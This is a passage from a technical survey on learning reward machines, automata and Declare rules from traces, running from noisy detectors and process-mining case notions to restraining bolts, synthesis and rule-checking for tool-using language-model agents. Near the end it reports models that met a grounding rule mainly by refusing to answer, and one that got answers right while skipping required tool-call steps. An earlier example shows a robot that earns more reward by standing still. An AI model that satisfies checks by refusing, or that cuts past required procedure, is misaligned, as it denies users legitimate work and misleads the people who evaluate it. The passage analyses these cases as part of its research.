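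This would work badly with the three letters of the delivery rule. If the program cuts pood after the first letter and adds three random letters, 8 of the 27 possible results obey the rule, but the program labels all 27 as failures. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume most random sequences are wrong, which is more plausible for images. But random images may be too easy to reject, because a network can learn to spot them without learning that a second pickup is forbidden.

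Zhan and colleagues first tested the sequence model on three automata with known propositions, using 1,000 sequences from each. The best version classified every test sequence correctly, as did ALERGIA, an older automaton learner. When they added random noise to the propositions in the training data, LATMOS scored up to 79% and ALERGIA scored 0. This comparison puts ALERGIA at a disadvantage because it needs exact matches. If the propositions were coded as 0 and 1, rounding would have restored about 94% of the values at that noise level.

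The second test used videos of people cooking or repairing bicycles. With the two better video encoders, LATMOS told correct runs from incorrect ones 87% and 91% of the time. It also raised accuracy in identifying which of 629 steps a person was performing, from 35% to 46% with one encoder and from 37% to 45% with the other. Memory of earlier steps helps because some steps look alike, such as two almost identical frames captioned "add salt" and "add sugar". Captions already make this distinction, and when the encoder received them, LATMOS reduced step-recognition accuracy from 87% to 85% with captions alone and from 81% to 63% with captions and video together.

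In the third test, a simulated robot had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. LATMOS learned from images of 36 small grids and then guided a search for plans. The search often explored few states beyond those on the plan it found.

These results show that a learner can be useful without hand-chosen symbols, but it doesn't give the user a readable rule. Its states and letters are lists of numbers, so the manager can't look for a missing condition or replace one rule with another.

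*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) stays closer to an ordinary automaton. One network assigns each observation to one of a fixed number of symbols, and tables of probabilities determine the next state and the reward. Training adjusts the network and tables together until they predict the rewards the agent received. If the robot lost reward for carrying two vases but not for carrying two books, training would favour giving vases and books different symbols. The method generally earned more reward than recurrent neural networks in small navigation tasks. The user chooses the number of states, and 5 and 30 gave similar results. But the experiments supplied the true number of symbols, five, which a user wouldn't normally know. The symbols have no names, as in Shehab and colleagues' method for inferring letters from an expert's policy, so someone still has to work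 out what each one means.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Even well-chosen propositions are only as good as the program that detects them. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced Prob-IRM, which treats each detection as uncertain. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends it to larger problems. The later version works roughly like this:

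1. Use Bayes' theorem to turn each sensor reading into the probability that the event happened.
2. Draw ten definite traces from each uncertain one, including each event with its probability.
3. Give each different trace a weight that increases with the number of times it was drawn.
4. Find the reward machine with the lowest total cost, which is its own size plus the weights of the traces it gets wrong.
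5. Let the agent use this machine, and return to step 2 if the machine's predictions too often disagree with how the episodes end.

Step 1 matters because even a good sensor can give many false alarms about a rare event. In one example, a grid has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell. When it reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that the cell has a coffee machine, because false reports from the other 106 cells make up about a third of all coffee reports.

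Wrong detections therefore enter the search as extra traces with low weights. Suppose the warehouse has an acceptable shift recorded as pod and an unacceptable one recorded as ppd, and each recording has a 10% chance that its middle event is wrong, with o mistaken for p or p for o. On average, the ten traces drawn from the first shift are nine pod and one ppd, all labelled acceptable. The ten from the second are nine ppd and one pod, all labelled unacceptable. The delivery rule gets two of the twenty traces wrong, while Response(pickup, delivery) gets ten wrong. If the traces have equal weights, the search would choose the delivery rule as long as the penalty for its extra state is smaller than the penalty for the eight additional mistakes that Response makes.

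Prob-IRM would fail on this example, though, because it merges consecutive identical labels before the search begins. This turns ppd into pd and removes the violation. For it to learn the delivery rule, the user would need to record something that happens between two pickups, such as the robot leaving the shelf.

The 2024 experiments used tasks such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office. With one uncertain detector, agents often did as well as those with hand-written reward machines, even when only 80% of detections were genuine. At that level, they did worse on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. With three uncertain detectors, the lowest practical rate of genuine detections was about 75%, and at 50% the program didn't finish within 24 hours.

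The 2026 version solved all the office tasks reliably when 90% of detections were genuine. At 80%, it struggled with the four-place task in one set of maps. A learner that assumes every label is correct did well on these tasks with perfect sensors, but much worse with noisy ones. At 80%, agents did well on tasks with up to three places to visit, started to do worse at four and did very badly at five. If each of five detections has an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time, before counting false alarms elsewhere.

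All these tests assume no uncertainty about whether each episode succeeded or failed. The learned machine may also reflect the sensors, not just the task. When three detectors were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better on the coffee task than agents with the correct hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, false readings gradually strengthened the agent's belief that the task was finished, so episodes could end too early. This belief built up more slowly with the learned machine. That helps an agent with those sensors, but it doesn't make the learned machine a more accurate statement of the goal.

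Vision-language models can also serve as detectors. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written description of the task instead of behaviour, but its tests show how much detection errors can reduce success. A simulated robot that had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both succeeded 53% of the time when a model labelled the images and 97% with correct labels. In three other tasks with the same robot, the model's labels worked as well as correct ones, partly because the program used knowledge of what is physically possible. For example, it could discount an "open" label on a locked drawer. Without such knowledge, success at opening the drawer and window fell from 98% to 49%.

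### What counts as one case

In business logs, someone also has to decide which events belong to the same trace. Suppose a warehouse receives two orders, each for two parcels. For the first order, the robot picks up parcels 1 and 2 and delivers parcel 2, but parcel 1 gets lost. For the second, it picks up parcels 3 and 4 and delivers both. The last two columns give the share of traces that satisfy each rule for pickups and deliveries.

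| One case for each | Traces | Response | AlternateResponse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | p, pd, pd, pd | 75% | 75% |
| Order | ppd, ppdd | 100% | 0% |

Grouping by order hides the lost parcel, because the delivery of parcel 2 satisfies Response for both pickups. Grouping by parcel reveals the loss but can't show that the robot carried two parcels at once, because the second pickup is in a different trace. The 0% for orders doesn't prove that the robot carried two at once either, because two robots carrying one parcel each could produce the same traces. Checking that every parcel arrives requires one case per parcel, and checking that a robot carries one object at a time requires one case per robot and shift.

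Process miners call this mixing of separate activities within one case *divergence*. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) describes it with the same events and notes that a log grouped by purchase order no longer shows which pickup belongs to which delivery. The opposite problem, *convergence*, arises when one event concerns several cases. If a customer pays three invoices at once and each invoice is a case, the payment appears in all three traces and looks like three payments. *Flattening* a log, which means forcing it into one kind of case, can cause both problems.

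Kumar (2026), in *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes*, looks for a better way to group events into cases, using an online shop's log of 1,000 events, 114 orders and 50 packages. One package may hold goods from several orders, so treating each order as a case gives 114 traces but copies some packing events into several of them. Kumar instead puts two orders in the same case if a chain of shared packages connects them, which gives 40 cases without copying any event. Kumar doesn't link orders through products or customers, because a popular product would connect unrelated orders.

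These larger cases also affect Response rules. The largest contains eleven orders, so a single payment after the last of them would satisfy Response(place order, pay order) for all eleven. Another 19 cases would violate Response(place order, create package) because the log ends before anyone packed the goods, although nobody had necessarily done anything wrong. Kumar also mines the 114 order traces separately to find the usual course of an order.

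*Object-centric* logs list every object that an event concerns, so the analyst can later pick a *viewpoint*, the type of object whose history makes up a trace (*A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes*, 2026). The same log can provide parcel traces for one rule and robot traces for another. Software logs require a similar choice, since a program's events can be grouped by user, by request or by the file they affect.

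The choice of activity names also affects which rules a miner finds. If the warehouse log has separate names for deliveries to two docks, and half of the parcels go to each, then Response(pickup, delivery to dock 1) and the same rule for dock 2 each hold for only half of the parcels. A miner with an 80% threshold would discard both rules, even though every parcel is delivered.

Event names can also be too general. Suppose workers scan each parcel at pickup and again at delivery, and the log calls both events "scan". If the robot carries only one parcel at a time and never delivers without a pickup, its gripper is empty at the end of the shift exactly when the number of scans is even. LTLf can't express whether a count is even, so a learner restricted to LTLf could no longer find the rule.

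## Giving a learned goal to another agent

A rule about pickups and deliveries doesn't mention wheels or motors, so a user can give it to a robot that moves quite differently from the one that produced the traces. A policy is harder to reuse because it specifies an action for each state, and the new robot may have different actions and sensors. A robot given the rule still has to work out how to follow it, and will also follow any mistakes in the rule.

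### Restraining bolts

In *Star Wars*, owners attach a restraining bolt to a droid to limit what it does. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The bolt is a separate device with its own sensors, and it works much like a reward machine. Its sensors produce the letters that move a DFA for a formula in LTLf or in LDLf, an extension of LTLf that can express everything a DFA can. After each step, the bolt sends the agent the DFA's new state q and adds a bonus to the agent's usual reward if q is accepting. The agent then chooses its next action based on q and its own features s.

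The agent never sees the letters that the DFA reads. Suppose the robot must deliver each vase before picking up anything else, and only the bolt can tell vases from books. The DFA moves to the carrying state when the robot picks up a vase, but stays in the idle state when it picks up a book. The robot can therefore learn from the DFA's state to go straight to the drop-off point with a vase and to collect a second book after the first.

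De Giacomo and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (s, q) finds an optimal policy. Their proof assumes that once s, q and the action are known, the bolt's current readings don't help to predict its next ones. This assumption fails in one of their own tests, the video game Breakout, because only the bolt's readings include the bricks, and which bricks disappear next depends on which are left.

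The agents still learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only bounce the ball, after an hour of training, and for one that could also fire at the bricks, after five minutes. In Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot beeps on coloured cells, two kinds of robot fitted with bolts learned to visit the colours in a fixed order. De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits so that every run would find a policy that obeyed the rule, so the tests show that the method can work but don't measure how quickly or how often it does.

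A bolt rewards good behaviour but doesn't block bad behaviour, so its effect depends on what it rewards. Suppose a bolt for the delivery rule gives a reward of 1 at every step that ends in an accepting state. A robot that stands still remains in idle and earns 3 in three steps, while one that produces pod earns only 1. Ignoring discounting, the robot will learn never to pick anything up unless its own reward for a delivery is more than 2. De Giacomo and colleagues include a proposition for the end of an episode, which allows the bolt to give its reward only once, at the end. Standing still and delivering then earn the same from the bolt, so the robot's choice between them depends on its own reward.

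### Imitating an expert with different abilities

In 2020, De Giacomo and colleagues replaced the bolt's hand-written formula with a DFA learned from an expert that can label its runs but can't describe the task. They used the bolt's sensors to turn the expert's runs into traces, learned a DFA from the traces with L\*, and trained another agent using a bolt with this DFA. The traces record events rather than actions, so nobody has to match the learner's actions to the expert's.

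L\* needs a teacher, but here it has only a fixed set of labelled traces, so De Giacomo and colleagues simulate the teacher. The simulated teacher answers "no" to a membership query if the trace is labelled negative in the set, and "yes" otherwise. It approves a hypothesis that fits all the labels, and otherwise returns a trace that the hypothesis misclassifies.

The teacher therefore accepts every unrecorded trace, whereas the one that Agostinelli and colleagues used for business logs rejects them. Suppose the set contains only the five warehouse traces, with pd, d and pod as positive and p and ppd as negative. L\* queries pp and po early on. Neither is in the set, so the teacher accepts both, and the final DFA must accept them too. A bolt with this DFA would reward a robot for picking up two objects and delivering neither. De Giacomo and colleagues mention other possible defaults, such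 as random answers, and say that the method depends on having enough good and bad traces.

They tried it on three games, with an expert whose actions made the game easier.

| Game | Task | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | clear the columns from left to right | fires bullets at the bricks | bounces a ball off the paddle |
| Sapientino | beep on colours in a given order, with no wrong beeps | moves up, down, left and right | drives forwards or backwards and turns |
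| Minecraft | collect resources and use tools in sequence | jumps straight to any resource or tool | has to drive across the grid |

In all three games, the learned DFA was consistent with the task and the learner mastered the harder version. The DFA was usually not equivalent to the original formula, but De Giacomo and colleagues call it close enough. They don't say how many traces they used, how the DFAs differed from the formulas or how often the learners succeeded. They omit the learning curves because these resembled the ones from 2019.

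The experiment is also easier than the situation it represents. De Giacomo and colleagues labelled the traces using a known formula, so the labels contained no mistakes. They could also choose propositions to suit the formula, such as one for each completed column in Breakout. The results support the claim that a DFA can transfer a task from one agent to another, but they are much weaker evidence that a DFA can capture a task that nobody has been able to write down.

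### Planning with a learned task

An agent with a bolt has to break the rule during training, because it learns what the rule forbids by losing reward. That may be harmless in a simulator but not in a warehouse. If a model of the environment is available, a program can instead compute in advance a strategy that completes the task whatever happens. This is called *synthesis*. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) combines synthesis with a task learned from demonstrations.

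Watanabe and colleagues represent the task as a *probabilistic DFA*, which gives each transition a probability and each accepting state a probability of stopping there. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the automaton accepts every trace whose probability is above zero. They assume that people demonstrate the behaviour they prefer more often, so they use −log(probability) as a preference cost. If eight of ten demonstrations end at dock 1 and two at dock 2, the preference cost is 0.22 for dock 1 and 1.61 for dock 2.

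All demonstrations are positive, so there are no negative examples to prevent state merging from overgeneralising. Statistical tests and a hand-written safety formula limit the merging instead. The program labels each state of the prefix tree with the state that the safety formula's DFA reaches after the same prefix, and merges two states only if their labels match. After every merge, the learned automaton therefore still accepts only traces that satisfy the safety formula.

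Suppose the warehouse demonstrations are ε and pd, and the safety rule forbids a second pickup before a delivery. The prefixes ε and p have different labels, because a pickup is safe after ε but not after p. The program can't merge them, so it can't learn to accept pp, even though nobody supplied a negative trace. But a safety rule can only forbid things, so the requirement that a delivery follow a pickup has to come from the demonstrations.

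In one test, an underwater robot had to avoid coral and visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. From 1,000 sampled traces, the program learned an automaton with the correct structure and with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the robot visited the fish first, which the learned task allowed. A copied policy might have failed after this change.

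Another test used the five demonstrations of recharging, lava and water from earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. Their method had taken 95 seconds to learn a formula from them, and the new program took less than 0.01 seconds. But the new program also wrongly learned that the robot must reach the charger one step after leaving the drying carpet, because it did so in every demonstration that used the carpet. This kind of mistake matters more in synthesis than in description. On a map where every charger is several steps from the carpet, a robot that got wet could not recharge without breaking the learned rule.

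When set to merge states more readily, the program lost the drying rule and required only that the robot reach a charger. Adding the safety formula fixed this. But the formula already contained the rules to avoid lava and not to charge while wet, which the earlier learners had to discover. The demonstrations supplied only the aim of recharging and the preferences about how to do it.

To plan, the program models the robot and its surroundings as players who take turns in a game. It combines this game with the learned automaton, so that each move has a preference cost as well as a cost in energy or distance. Working backwards from the finished task, it calculates which combinations of total costs the robot can guarantee whatever the surroundings do. The user then chooses among the *Pareto-optimal* strategies, which are those for which no other strategy guarantees a lower total for every cost.

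When the fish could swim around, the program found six such combinations. One guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.7, while another allowed 59 for energy but only 20.0 for preference. In 1,000 simulated plays where the environment moved at random, the robot always finished the task within the limits. Watanabe and colleagues also used a real robot arm, which learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations. One demonstration was three times as long as the best, and the arm followed the most common and fastest method.

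In the last test, the arm had to pour three liquors, with the third one at the end, while a person might borrow the bottles. The program learned the task from three demonstrations and a safety rule, which Watanabe and colleagues describe as never pouring the third liquor before the other two. Their formula, G(o₂ → X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁)), forbids pouring the other two only at the step immediately after the third. This works if pours are the only events recorded. If any other event can come between two pours, the formula allows the wrong order, so even a short safety rule written by specialists needs to be checked against the events that can be recorded.

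### Agents built from a project's history

Software projects keep detailed records of how people work on them. Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, used such a record to specify agents based on language models. Their method, PM4AA, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Extract an event log from the project's repository, the online store of its code and discussions.
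2. Give each contributor exactly one role, using fixed rules. A maintainer, for example, has made at least 20 changes to the code across three or more kinds of task.
3. Split the log by role.
4. For each role, mine a graph of which activity follows which, a flowchart and Declare rules with a support of at least 50%.
5. Have a language model describe each role's work in words.
6. Give the results to an AI coding tool, which designs and writes the agents.

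PM4AA was applied to Commitizen, an open-source project with 21,488 events over eight years. The Declare rules were informative for only two of the eight roles: automated accounts, and people who report or discuss issues without changing code. Each of the other six roles had only one type of activity in the log, so there was no order of activities to find. Three quarters of all events belonged to the issue reporters.

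The 50% support threshold is also low for rules meant to guide an agent. The paper's rule Existence(closed) requires every issue to be closed at some point, but it could fail for up to half of the issues and still reach the coding tool, which used the Declare rules for policy checks and approvals. Other instructions can't have come from the log alone. The issue reporter's specification warns against closing issues without strong evidence that they are resolved, but the log doesn't record how strong the evidence was, so a language model probably added the warning. The coding tool also merged four of the roles into a single agent for writing code.

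Bala and colleagues gave the finished program three issues. It sent the technical writer a request for a fuller project description, the coding agent a request for a simple function, and the bot a report of crashes with large files. The bot labelled the issue and assigned a reviewer. All three choices were sensible, but Bala and colleagues present them only as sanity checks. None tested whether an agent would follow a mined rule when the rule hindered it.

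Ten students and university staff then read the specifications of four agents and rated them from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how clearly the specifications stated the agent's inputs and tasks and for how easy it would be to work with, and 3 for how easily one could trace a mistake. The lowest median, 2, was for how clearly the specification stated when the agent may act alone and when it must wait for a person. For the technical writer, this median was only 1.5. The low score is understandable, because an event log records that somebody published a change but not whether they needed permission. The participants only read the specifications, so the study doesn't show how the agents would behave.

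A related line of research, *agent system mining*, extracts models of several interacting agents from an event log. Bala and colleagues describe its tools, such as Agent Miner, as ways to analyse or simulate an existing process, whereas PM4AA produces agents to work in it.

### Process rules and goals as separate inputs

A mined specification of a role mixes what the process permits with what the people in that role were trying to achieve. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining one set of rules for everyone in a process and a goal for each agent. Both the rules and the goals are sets of traces, written as LTL formulas.

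Their example is a travel expense claim. The traveller marks the claim as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler judges the documentation of customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones. The traveller's goal is to get the claim approved. The handler's goal is to approve well-documented claims and reject or return the others, and the manager's is only to reach some decision. The process rules allow either label, so they don't determine which one the traveller will choose.

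That depends on what the traveller expects of the others. If one controller directs all three agents, it can label poorly documented claims as internal and have the manager approve them. If the traveller decides alone and expects the manager to refuse every internal claim, only the customer-facing label works. If each agent does its best and expects the others to do the same, the traveller sends well-documented claims to the handler and poorly documented ones to the manager, who might still approve them.

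The goals also allow a new kind of monitoring. A *guardrail* is the set of strategies that an agent may use, and a violation occurs when no strategy in the set could have produced the agent's behaviour so far. Suppose the guardrail contains only strategies that guarantee approval for a traveller who expects the manager to refuse. Marking a claim as internal is then a violation, even though it breaks no process rule, and the monitor can identify that action as the cause. Computing the guardrail can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, but checking a history against it is fast.

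All this takes both the rules and the goals as given. De Giacomo and colleagues leave for future work an extension of agent system mining that discovers strategies from event data. Discovering an agent's strategy would still not be the same as discovering its goal, since one strategy may fit several goals.

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers, discusses where the rules might come from. It calls the limits on an agent's choices a *frame*. *Normative* frames state what is required or forbidden, and *operational* frames state how to do the work. The manifesto notes that goals remain "largely implicit" in formal process languages, and that people usually use Declare to constrain how work proceeds, not to mark obligations or prohibitions.

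Calvanese and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain frames. Language models could write them from documents, or rule mining could infer them from the traces of "well-behaved agents". The manifesto lists this as an open challenge and gives no procedure. Mining also requires knowing which agents behaved well, which is hard to judge without the rules it is supposed to find. Calvanese and colleagues expect that recovering roles, goals and policies from companies' older workflow software could occupy the industry for years.

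### Who writes the rules for tool-using agents

Language-model agents that search files or call other programs already produce suitable traces, because each tool call is an event. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about these traces. For example, G(search → F cite) requires a citation at some point after every search. A program scores each trace by the weighted share of rules the trace satisfies, without using another model as a judge.

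For the benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez wrote code that carries out each procedure correctly and records the trace, and a program generated these rules from that trace. For real use, they expect experts in the field to write the rules. Since the rules were not learned from observed behaviour, the experiments show what an agent can do with a correct specification, which is the best case for a learned one.

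A program can enforce some of the rules while the agent works by checking each tool call before it runs. It can block a call that would break a rule about order, just as it could refuse a second pickup. It can't enforce "a citation must follow" this way, because the citation may still come until the run ends. When the program blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the agent go ahead if it insisted, the average score rose for five of seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87. The same model scored only 0.53 under a stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations, because it had no chance to recover.

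The rules can also serve as a reward, as in a restraining bolt. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way. Its share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. It also improved on kinds of procedure that were not in the training data. Half of the reward was for compliance and the other half was for correct answers and similarity to the recorded solution, so the rules alone may not account for the whole gain.

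A separate test required every name, file path or number in a language model's answer to appear in the output of some tool. A stricter prompt made models satisfy this rule more often, but the larger models did so mostly by refusing to answer. A refusal mentions nothing that needs support, so it satisfies the rule vacuously, much like a robot that stands still.

Elkoussy and Perez don't examine how people make mistakes when writing such rules, or how those mistakes affect the scores and the training. Learning the rules from agents' traces might save experts some work, but treating every trace with a correct final answer as a positive example would be risky. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the benchmark tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. A learner that used DeepSeek's correctly answered runs as positive examples would learn to permit the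 shortcuts the rules were meant to prevent.
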